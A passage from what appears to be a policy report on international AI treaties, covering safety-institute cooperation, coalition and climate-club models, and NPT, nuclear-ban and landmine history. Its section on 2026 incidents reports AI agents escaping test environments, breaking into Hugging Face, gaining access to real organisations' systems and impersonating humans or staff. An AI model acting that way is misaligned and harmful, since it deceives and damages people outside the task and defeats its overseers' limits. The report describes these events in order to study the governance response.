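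Incident reporting would thus take substantial legislative work in most of these countries, even though it is the mildest of the four duties. An evaluation duty would be harder because it would have to apply to developers abroad. But having little law also has an advantage, because a country with no rule has nothing to repeal and can copy the treaty's wording. Countries that already have different thresholds may each defend their own.

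The study is a working paper, and the team is still revising the dataset. It has other problems besides the Korean one. The abstract refers to sixteen jurisdictions, but the conclusion, which leaves out subnational ones, refers to fifteen. Taiwan has evaluation rules in the summary table but none in the text. An AI model helped extract about 80% of the records, though researchers checked each against the original. The team also lacked fluency in Korean, German, Arabic and Hebrew. The EU scores well partly because the framework is based in part on the EU's AI Act.

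More seriously, the mapping records what rules require, not what people do. The Japanese and Emirati cases suggest that it understates the pressure on some companies. It also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. Still, these problems probably don't change the main result. Even if the team had missed 50 binding provisions, adding them would raise the binding share only from 22% to about 31%.

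### What the safety institutes could promise each other

Gradualists need somewhere for shared practice to develop, and the obvious place is the network of government AI institutes. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), the network has ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

The members have already tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes an exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes a later exercise on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. That exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and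 cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (European Commission, 2025).

Joint testing would become semi-binding if members added a specific duty and a penalty for failing to meet it. For example, each institute could promise to run an agreed set of tests on two frontier models a year and send the results to the others within 30 days. A member that missed two deadlines would stop receiving the others' results until it had caught up. Because each institute would be making promises only about its own work, most governments could probably start without a new law.

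Incident reports could work the same way. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A 72-hour rule would have required AISI to notify the other institutes by 31 July. That seems feasible, since AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and a confidential first notice could be much shorter than a public report.

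The main weakness is that companies choose which models to submit to AISI, so a company that disliked sending results abroad could stop submitting models. Of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The network would give governments earlier warnings, but most members would have to rely on other authorities to respond to them.

The network's recent history doesn't suggest hardening either. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator at the same time, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. A focus on measurement may keep the United States involved, but it doesn't create duties or penalties. Chatham House still considers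 the network the most viable host for teams that could respond to an AI crisis across borders.

### Why a crisis might succeed where diplomacy has not

Chatham House thinks the obstacles to ordinary diplomacy are structural. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so an international agreement offers it little. China cannot accept outside access to model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology and have become somewhat less willing to accept strict rules. A crisis could change this by making inaction visibly worse than cooperation.

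The evidence comes from three crises with very different results. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments adopted tougher rules on bank capital and created the Financial Stability Board. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It changed how Britain prepares for cyberattacks but led to very little international governance. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet governments set up few lasting arrangements for dealing with the next such threat.

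Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, it falls in a field with trusted experts, and institutions already exist to deal with it. This is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish all four conditions. People could also explain every failure afterwards by pointing to whichever condition was missing, so the theory is useful for forecasting only if they apply it before they know how governments will respond.

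A crisis can also push governments apart. COVID-19 led to vaccine nationalism, and the United States responded to the security scare over Anthropic's models in June 2026 by cutting off foreigners. Even a successful response may serve middle powers poorly. After the financial crisis, countries outside the negotiations had to live with rules that richer economies had written.

### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

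In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said the agents had exploited weaknesses in the test environment and retrieved answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

Other cases soon followed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. In the AISI incident, one agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes a case in October, when agents in an outside evaluation probed a research organisation's website and impersonated its staff but did not reach any private data.

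Governments then took several steps:

- **4 August:** The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.
- **21 September:** Finland and Norway published the Call for Control.
- **Late September:** The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.
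- **28 October:** Leaders behind the Call discussed incident reporting, and Singapore's prime minister then suggested a pilot.

None of these steps created a binding duty, and the incidents may not have caused all of them. The White House finished its framework only weeks after the break-in, so officials had probably begun work on it before then. Trump and Xi had many other reasons to talk. The Call is the most likely to have been a response, because the summer's events made its demands look urgent. But in September 2025 campaigners had already asked for an international agreement on AI "red lines" by the end of 2026. The incidents may have persuaded more leaders to sign, or to sign sooner, without giving them the idea.

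### The comparison with Chernobyl

Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986. Experts finished a draft treaty by mid-August, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October. The convention requires parties to notify affected states "forthwith" of an accident whose radioactive release could matter for safety in another country.

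If the deadlines had run from the break-in at Hugging Face, the draft would have been due in early November 2026 and adoption in mid-December. At the end of October, the leaders behind the Call were still talking about a pilot.

Chernobyl was in some ways well suited to prompting a treaty. Radiation crossed borders, everyone soon knew its source, and Soviet officials admitted the accident only after Sweden detected the fallout. The treaty directly addressed that failure to notify other countries. In 2026 the best-known victim was an American company attacked by another American company's agents, and no foreign government had to detect the danger itself.

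The 1986 negotiators also had an institution and a text to work from. Chatham House gives part of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provided a place to negotiate. In 1985, the agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents. Chernobyl therefore also supports the case for gradual hardening, because the crisis led states to make binding a practice that experts had already described.

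However, Chernobyl does not fit all of Chatham House's conditions, because it harmed the Soviet Union and parts of Europe far more than the United States or Japan. States may not need to suffer equal harm to agree to a treaty that requires something as easy as a prompt warning. They took longer to accept more demanding duties, and adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how parties regulate and run their power plants, only in 1994.

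### Whether 2026 already counts against the crisis view

An incident's death toll is a poor guide to whether it will lead to a treaty. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters in the first months, a tiny fraction of the toll of COVID-19, yet it led to a treaty within six months. An AI agent that shut down hospitals or payment systems in several countries while its developer kept quiet could plausibly lead to a treaty on incident reporting. Limits on training would probably require a worse incident, one that frightened both Washington and Beijing and that neither could blame on the other.

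By this standard, the incidents of summer 2026 were a weak trigger. The experts were credible and a network of institutes existed, but the harm was small and uneven, and many people could see the incidents as faults in badly designed tests. WannaCry did far more visible damage but changed little internationally, so the slow response in 2026 is roughly what Chatham House's theory would predict.

The lack of an official draft treaty within four months of the break-in does count against the stronger claim that any alarming cross-border incident will open the way to binding rules. Suppose a draft had a 30% chance of appearing in that time if the claim were true and a 5% chance if it were false. Someone who began 50% confident in the claim would then be about 42% confident after seeing no draft. That is a modest change, and it would take several more such incidents without a draft treaty to make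 the claim look really doubtful.

Supporters could make their view easier to test by saying in advance which incidents should lead to action. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that thresholds can single out incidents that need cross-border coordination. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. It points out that a text on cutting hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in cooling, was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment. Singapore's proposed pilot could produce a similar draft for AI incidents if participants agree on which incidents to report and how soon.

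## When joining pays: costs, free riding and domestic approval

Supporters of an early treaty among middle powers think a country can gain by joining before the United States and China do, while supporters of a US-China agreement expect an early member to bear costs and get little safety in return. Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution treaties, where a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with countries that do nothing. Their models help show what the decision to join depends on, though they cannot predict what Canada or Japan will do about AI.

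### The basic coalition model

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties can last when no third party can enforce them. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, present a simpler version of Barrett's model, taken from his 2003 book.

Each of *N* identical states decides whether to contribute to a common goal. A contribution costs the contributing state *c* and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no state contributes on its own. But *c* is smaller than *Nb*, so all the states would be better off if they all contributed.

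If *k* states join a treaty and contribute, each member gets *kb* − *c* and each outsider gets *kb*. A member that leaves while the others keep contributing loses *b* but saves *c*, which is larger, so it gains by leaving. A treaty whose remaining members would keep contributing after a departure will therefore lose members.

A treaty is stable only if one departure would make it collapse. A member that leaves then gets zero instead of *kb* − *c*, so it stays if *kb* is at least *c*. The stable coalition size is the smallest *k* that meets this condition.

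Take 20 states, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5.

| States in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | No outsiders |

Three members would be better off with no treaty, so they would stop contributing. Four members each gain 0.5, and none would leave, because the other three would then stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing. A fifth state would not join, because it gets 4 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member. The stable size is therefore four. The 20 states together gain 66 from the four-member treaty, a fifth of the 330 they would gain if everyone joined.

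In the model, states have little reason to join early. If the 20 states decide in turn, and each can see the earlier decisions, the first 16 refuse because they know the last four will have to join or get nothing. A government should join early only if it thinks the treaty would fail without it.

A lower contribution cost, *c*, makes the coalition smaller. If *c* fell to 1.5, two states would be enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and the other 18 would free ride. If *c* rose to 19.5, all 20 would have to join, but each would gain only 0.5. McEvoy and Stranlund confirm Barrett's claim that cooperation is greatest when countries need it least.

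The cost of checking compliance has a similar effect. In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, members pay for a body that audits them and fines cheats. This makes some treaties too expensive to form, but the ones that form have more members. In the example, if inspections cost each member another 1, the treaty would need five members instead of four. These costs matter for AI because limits on training would need a lot of verification.

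More complicated versions give similar results. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) models a climate treaty whose members decide together how much to cut emissions. As more countries join, each must cut more, so leaving becomes more tempting. He finds that if countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable, however many countries there are.

### Member benefits and outside penalties

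The basic model gives members nothing that outsiders lack. Suppose that each member also receives a benefit *p*, such as chips, access to models or the results of evaluations. Suppose too that an outside power imposes a penalty *r* on each state that joins. A state deciding whether to join a coalition that will carry on either way should join if

*b* + *p* ≥ *c* + *r*.

Suppose *b* is still 1 and *c* is still 3.5, but membership also brings chips worth 3. If nobody punishes the state for joining, it gets 4 at a cost of 3.5, so it joins. If Washington threatens a tariff that would cost it 1, the total cost rises to 4.5 and it stays out. Any penalty above 0.5 would change its decision.

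A coalition has to control whatever it offers as *p*. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement could offer chips because its founders would include the main suppliers. A club of middle powers could share its own computing power, but it could not promise access to the best American models. The United States could supply much of *p* to a coalition it supported and impose a large *r* on one it opposed.

Some benefits are also hard to keep from outsiders. If members publish their evaluations, a country can read them without joining. Members could keep incident reports private, but an attack that spreads through an unwarned country may reach them too. Warning everyone would often be sensible, though it would remove one reason to join.

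### Climate clubs

Nordhaus's climate club is the best-known proposal for making *p* large. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

He gives an example for the United States, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and all other high-income countries already in the club. Without a tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would also bring it $36.7 billion a year in trade gains and avoid the $15.6 billion annual trade loss it would suffer as an outsider. In the notation above, *c* − *b* is $8.2 billion and *p* is $52.3 billion, so joining is worth $44.1 billion a year.

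Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. None joined without a tariff. At prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 3% or more achieved all the potential gains from cooperation. At $100, most preferred to pay the tariff, and even a 10% tariff did not get every country to join. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target because so few countries joined. A very strict AI treaty with moderate penalties could fail in the same way.

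The same penalty can bring in one middle power and leave another outside. Canada joined in 88% of the simulations with a tariff, the EU in 83%, Japan in 73%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. These differences depend mainly on how much carbon each economy uses and how much it trades, so they don't show which middle powers would be most likely to join an AI agreement.

Nordhaus's club depends on two conditions that an AI treaty might not meet. First, its tariffs benefit the members that impose them. An embargo on memory chips would hurt South Korea as well as its customers, so members would be more tempted to abandon the embargo. Second, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wants to change trade law to forbid retaliation. The United States would be free to retaliate against the members of an AI treaty it had not joined.

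Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. But according to *Earth stewardship*, the threat of restricting trade with non-parties was part of the reason the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded.

### Minimum-participation clauses

A treaty can reduce the risk of joining early by imposing no duties until enough states have ratified it. Suppose the treaty in the basic example takes effect only when 12 states have joined. Each of the 12 knows that the treaty won't take effect without it, so it joins, because it gets 8.5 by joining and zero by staying out. The thirteenth state still stays out, but the coalition is three times as large as before.

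Setting the threshold at 20 would in theory bring in every state, but in practice one state could block the treaty until the others paid it to join. The threat to abandon the treaty if one state stayed out would also be hard to believe, because the other 19 could each gain 15.5 by going ahead without it.

A threshold can help more when *p* grows with membership. Suppose each existing member adds 0.25 to what a new member gains, perhaps by opening its market to the others. A state that joins a working coalition of four gains 1 + 1 = 2 at a cost of 3.5, so it stays out. With ten existing members, it would gain 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, just enough to cover the cost, and later states would gain more. A treaty that took effect only once it had ten members could therefore grow to include all 20 states, whereas it would stall if it started with four.

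This is roughly what supporters of the middle-power treaty expect from its GDP and population thresholds. Nobody knows whether these are high enough, because that depends on how much *p* the members could offer at that size, which is unknown. The population threshold would also give India a lot of bargaining power. The Framework Convention's threshold of five ratifications is too low to have much of this effect.

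### Where AI differs from the model

States differ widely. The chip suppliers that matter most to an embargo would also have the highest costs (*c*), so the countries with the lowest costs might form a large coalition that achieves very little.

A bigger problem is that one non-member may defeat the purpose of an agreement. Each ton of carbon Canada cuts helps a little, whatever China does, but a ban on artificial superintelligence might give no protection unless every state that could build it takes part. As long as the United States and China stay outside, the *b* from a Canadian training limit is close to zero, and joining is worthwhile only if *p* is at least *c* + *r*. This is the strongest argument for starting with the two superpowers.

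Suppose both of them accepted a limit, and France was the only other country able to break it. France's participation would then decide whether the limit worked for anyone, including France. If its government believed in the danger, it would have little reason to free ride. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar possibility for climate policy, where each nation prefers to do its part as long as most others commit to theirs. The countries then mainly need to coordinate, and an early promise from one can reassure the others. But a government that doubts superintelligence is possible would still put *b* near zero.

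Non-members weaken incident reporting less than they weaken limits on training. A warning from Singapore can help Canada repair its systems whether or not China has joined. An early coalition of middle powers therefore makes more sense for reporting and testing than for limits on training, unless its penalties could get the superpowers to join.

For a state with no frontier developer, the cost *c* of a limit set at the frontier may also be very low. If *c* is below *b*, the state will join without inducement. But if nobody there was going to train such a model anyway, its promise does little to reduce the danger. A long list of signatories would then be weak evidence that the treaty worked. The much lower limit in the MIRI draft would raise *c* for these states.

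### The trade-off between wide and demanding treaties

If strict duties raise *c*, negotiators may have to choose between a strict treaty and one with many members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even when enforcement is weak.

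Downs and colleagues reply that states mostly choose treaties that require only modest changes. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. The Framework Convention could show the same pattern. It added few new rules for companies in Europe, so good compliance there would be weak evidence of how states would treat a more demanding duty.

In one illustration of the need for enforcement, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5% can last if each country would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty.

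A small group of reliable states might therefore be able to set and enforce stricter rules than a large group. Downs and colleagues think this could explain why many demanding agreements have few members, but they say they "do not know" whether states must choose between strict rules and a broad community.

Later evidence suggests that the trade-off between depth and participation is weaker than it sounds. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes had more ratifications. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* notes that the few studies of this kind give the trade-off little support.

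Drafters of an AI treaty could infer from this that offering help with testing might attract members, and that an arbitration clause need not deter them. But Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had managed to negotiate, and they accept that some of the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. Inspections of data centres or chip factories would probably also meet more resistance than most environmental monitoring does.

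According to Bernauer and colleagues' summary, the trade-off arises in Gilligan's (2004) model only when all members must set their policies at the same level. If members can accept different duties, a treaty can admit a reluctant state without weakening the rules for the others. Gilligan points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the states with market economies, and that its founders didn't exclude countries for being too protectionist.

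Giving members different duties could work well for AI testing and incident reporting. For example, Singapore could run tests for the whole group while a poorer member only reported incidents. It would work badly for a training limit, because a developer could move to the member with the weakest rule. The trade-off is therefore probably most serious for the duties that would do most to restrain frontier AI.

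### Getting a treaty approved at home

The discussion so far has treated each state as if it had one set of interests. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments while also trying to satisfy legislators, ministries, companies and voters at home. The agreements that would win approval at home make up what Putnam calls the leader's "win-set", and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

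When few possible deals would win domestic approval (a small "win-set"), agreement is less likely, but a leader can sometimes bargain for better terms. A Dutch minister could tell Washington and Beijing that parliament would not admit inspectors to chip-equipment factories unless the Netherlands got a seat on the governing council. But if parliament's demands became too strict, no deal would satisfy both parliament and the other governments.

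Leaders sometimes promise more than they can deliver. President Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and toured the country to win public support, but the Senate refused to approve it. Some Americans thought it was too harsh on the defeated powers, and others thought it was too lenient. Putnam calls this kind of failure "involuntary defection", because the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it approved.

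How easily a country can join a treaty depends heavily on its approval rules. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Middle powers would have good reason to wait for that vote before dismantling anything under a US-China agreement. In many countries a simple majority is enough, which makes approval easier for a government that controls its legislature. Even where ministers can ratify without a vote, they may need new laws to carry out the treaty.

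Putnam expects smaller, more dependent countries with open economies to be more supportive of international agreements in general, because they lose more when talks fail. This should make many middle powers more willing to join than the United States. For AI, though, a country that depends on American models may fear losing access to them more than it fears a failed treaty.

Industry can block a treaty that would benefit the country as a whole. In the earlier example, a state gains 4 from joining at a cost of 3.5. If its chipmakers bear 2.5 of that cost and receive none of the gain, everyone else is better off by 3. But that benefit is spread over millions of people, while the chipmakers' losses fall on a few large companies, which have a strong reason to lobby against joining. If the government paid the chipmakers 2.5, the rest of the country would still gain 0.5. Such compensation is possible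 whenever the country's total gain exceeds its total cost, but voters may dislike giving money to profitable companies.

Putnam argues that public attention often brings in groups who worry less about having no agreement, which shrinks the win-set. In his example, the Panama Canal negotiations, public controversy seems to have left both sides less room to compromise. An AI accident could instead enlarge the win-set by convincing voters that having no agreement was dangerous. If voters blamed a foreign company, though, they might prefer a ban on its products to a treaty.

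Division within a government can help an international agreement succeed. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding and used the summit to overcome opponents at home. The three countries carried out nearly all of their promises. A minister who wanted mandatory tests for AI models could use a treaty in the same way, especially if the deal also brought investment or jobs that parliament could not get by itself.

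### Drivers and blockers

The table gathers the main influences on a middle power's decision. "Approval" means domestic approval.

| Influence | Term | Effect on joining |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty would fail without this state | *b* | Driver: the state compares the whole treaty's benefit with none |
| The United States and China have accepted verified limits | *b* | Driver: a limit elsewhere now adds real protection |
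| An AI incident has crossed borders | *b*, approval | Usually a driver: the danger looks greater and voters may demand action |
| The treaty will go ahead anyway | *b* | Blocker: the state can enjoy most of the benefit from outside |
| A non-member can still build the dangerous system | *b* | Blocker for training limits, much less so for incident reporting |
| The state has no frontier developer or chip industry | *c* | Driver, though its promise may change little |
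| The duties are specific and strict | *c* | Blocker, especially if every member must meet the same standard |
| Members pay for inspections | *c* | Blocker, unless more members join to make the cost worthwhile |
| Only members get chips, computing power or market access | *p* | Driver, stronger if the benefit grows with membership |
| Outsiders can use the test results and warnings | *p* | Blocker: joining brings less that is exclusive |
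| An outside power threatens tariffs or loss of model access | *r* | Blocker |
| A strong industry bears most of the cost | Approval | Blocker, unless the government compensates it |
| The treaty needs more than a simple majority | Approval | Blocker: a minority can defeat it |
| Ministers already want the policy | Approval | Driver: they can use the treaty against opponents at home |

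## Whether great-power pressure brings middle powers in or keeps them out

In the coalition model, an outside penalty can cancel everything a state gains by joining a treaty. Arms treaties, whose outcomes are known, show how often this happens. By 1975 the United States wanted South Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. It later urged its allies to stay out of a treaty banning those weapons for everyone, and declined to join a landmine ban that most of them accepted. How much each treaty would have weakened the ally's own defence explains the results better than what the United States wanted.

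### How South Korea came to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty

South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975. In the meantime President Park Chung-hee, who doubted the American alliance, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) cites research that traces the programme largely to the Nixon administration's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country.

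Park needed plutonium, so he wanted a CANDU power reactor and a smaller research reactor from Canada, along with a French reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017) explains that both Canadian reactors suited him because they used heavy water and could run on natural uranium, which many countries sold, while South Korea's American reactors needed enriched uranium from the United States. Operators could also refuel a CANDU while it was running, which made the plutonium harder to track.

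In August 1973 a Canadian ambassador asked South Korea about ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the government replied that it had no immediate plans to do so. Canada's attitude changed in May 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. According to *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020), the Canadian cabinet decided that December to make NPT ratification a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and Canada's foreign minister told Seoul on 6 January 1975. South Korean ministers recommended accepting the condition on 23 January, President Park formally approved on 7 March, and his government ratified the treaty on 23 April.

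Jang and O'Mahoney both conclude that Canada's condition was decisive. Many scholars have credited American pressure, but the dates don't support this. On the day the ministers met, a US official told a Canadian diplomat that Washington had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with Seoul. The first American move to do so was a Senate resolution to defer a reactor loan, introduced on 7 March, nine days after Canadian diplomats heard that Park had made up his mind. The United States may still have influenced the decision indirectly, since O'Mahoney mentions a study which found that officials in Seoul thought American worries were behind the Canadian letter.

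The pressure that brought South Korea in therefore came mainly from Canada, a middle power. Canada was the only producer of heavy-water reactors on the market, so Park could not buy one elsewhere.

The treaty required South Korea to give up the right to a nuclear deterrent against North Korea just as Park was losing confidence in his ally. An official in Seoul told the US embassy that the defence ministry and the Korean CIA opposed ratification. But Park seems to have expected to give up much less than the treaty required, because he kept negotiating for the French plant and did not suspend the weapons programme until December 1976.

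It took American pressure to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. In September 1975 US Ambassador Richard Sneider demanded that Seoul cancel the French plant. The acting foreign minister refused and pointed out that Japan was doing the same thing. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). A month later the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter, but an American official told him it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs.

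Washington then combined threats with inducements. South Korea could have the Canadian reactor if it dropped the French plant, according to The Korea Times (2008). The United States also threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor, and promised to keep its troops in the country. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that Washington also threatened to break off the alliance. France was willing to give up the contract if someone repaid its company's costs, and the deal fell through in early 1976. The promise of protection restrained South Korea only while Seoul believed it. When President Carter ordered troop withdrawals in 1977, South Korea resumed work on nuclear technology with military uses.

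Japan's case shows that a great power can also quietly keep an ally out. In January 1972 President Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan "might take its time" over ratifying the NPT, so that potential enemies would stay worried. His adviser Henry Kissinger privately repeated the message, while the State Department half-heartedly favoured ratification. Opponents of ratification in Japan's governing party used this to argue that the Americans did not want it.

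After India's test, Kissinger reversed the policy. By September 1975 he was telling Tokyo that ratification would simplify American nuclear exports, and Japan ratified in June 1976. The American reversal was only part of the reason, because the Japanese government also cared about inspection terms and fuel for its power stations. But an observer in 1973 would probably have thought Japan's delay was purely its own choice. Observers could easily make the same mistake about a government that stays out of an AI agreement.

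### What the ratification records add

These cases cannot show whether alliances usually speed up ratification. Way and Sasikumar (2004) examined the question across countries. According to O'Mahoney, they considered a wide range of economic, security and political motives, and asked, for example, whether a defence pact changes how a state responds to dangerous surroundings and how industrial development interacts with high energy needs.

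*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) estimates some of the same influences. Verdier argues that the NPT's general terms were enough for states with little to lose by joining, such as Mexico. States with more to lose needed a separate bargain with a superpower, often a security guarantee. The most reluctant states would have required more than the superpowers were willing to give, so the superpowers left them out and sometimes punished them.

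To test this, Verdier followed 157 countries year by year until they ratified, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. He estimated how each characteristic changed a country's hazard, the rate at which countries still outside the treaty joined it.

| Characteristic | Change in the hazard of ratifying |
|---|---|
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Enduring rivalry with another state | −41% |
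| Member of the Rio Pact, the US-Latin American alliance | −57% |
| Income per person one standard deviation higher | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation higher | −23% |
| US aid per person one standard deviation higher | +4% |

In Verdier's model, a guarantee would raise a country's chance of ratifying in a given year from, say, 10% to about 17%, and an enduring rivalry would lower the same chance to about 6%. South Korea had both an American guarantee and a rivalry with North Korea. The two effects cancel out almost exactly, so the model gives no reason to expect South Korea to join early or late.

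The effect of guarantees is also less certain than the 71% figure makes it seem. Verdier's first version of the model found no statistically significant effect. He found one only after he treated the Rio Pact countries separately, and he has no ready explanation for why they were slow to join. The estimate also cannot show why a guarantee helped. It may have made a bomb unnecessary, or it may have given the superpower leverage, since the superpower could threaten to withdraw it.

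Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues that US pressure is a poor explanation for changes in NPT membership over time. He finds that states joined more readily when the regime looked effective, as judged by its overall membership, verification, enforcement and record of cooperation. Verdier's results partly support this. Countries ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the nuclear suppliers had stopped coordinating and inspections were weak. But Verdier finds no sign that a larger membership attracted other countries.

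Records of reactor sales probably understate pressure, because they would show the completed sales but not the threats that preceded them. O'Mahoney notes that suppliers never had to carry out their threats against Italy, Japan and South Korea, because all three ratified.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

In 2015, 160 states endorsed an initiative on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Japan had backed such statements since 2013, but it voted against negotiating a ban when the question came before the UN in October 2016. The United States had sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote no and to stay away from any talks.

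The Netherlands abstained in that vote but attended the talks because its parliament had asked the government to. It then cast the only vote against the treaty, which 122 states adopted in July 2017. No NATO member joined in the following eight years, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Australia.

Joining would have removed part of these countries' defence. The treaty bars parties from encouraging anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, so they could no longer have relied on American nuclear threats to deter an attack. Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Türkiye would also have had to send away the American bombs that, by most accounts, they host. Many of these governments would probably have refused even without a paper from Washington.

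The Philippines and Thailand help separate the two explanations. Both are American treaty allies that ratified the ban. Neither hosts American nuclear weapons or builds its defence around them, and the Philippine constitution already sets a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory. An alliance with the United States was therefore not enough to keep a country out. The allies that stayed out were those that would have lost, under the treaty, a protection that only the United States provided.

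### The landmine treaty

Canada led the negotiations on a ban on anti-personnel mines. More than 120 governments signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, but the United States, China and Russia did not. The American government had asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean Peninsula, and the other negotiators refused.

Most American allies joined anyway, including Britain, Germany, France, Japan and Australia. They had to destroy their stocks of a weapon they hardly needed at home, and NATO's main defences stayed the same. Canada also declared that its forces could take part in joint operations with a country that still used mines, as long as they did not actively assist in banned activities. This removed most of the conflict between the treaty and the alliance.

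South Korea stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Mines along the border would slow a North Korean attack, and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres away. The United States also wanted to keep those mines, so South Korea's refusal alone doesn't show whether the alliance or the border mattered more.

Finland is a better test because it had no American guarantee until it entered NATO in 2023. It still stayed out of the mine ban treaty until 2012 because its army wanted mines for the Russian border. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the treaty. Great-power pressure explains these decisions only if a threat from Russia counts as pressure.

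The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapon sales between countries, gives a similar result. The United States had never ratified the treaty when President Trump "unsigned" it in April 2019 (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Canada joined two months later. The stakes were lower, since the treaty requires governments to assess their arms exports but takes no weapons away from their own forces.

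### American pressure on digital rules

An ally that adopts an AI rule seldom puts its defence directly at risk. Economic penalties are more common, and in 2025 Washington used them repeatedly against taxes and regulations that affected American technology companies.

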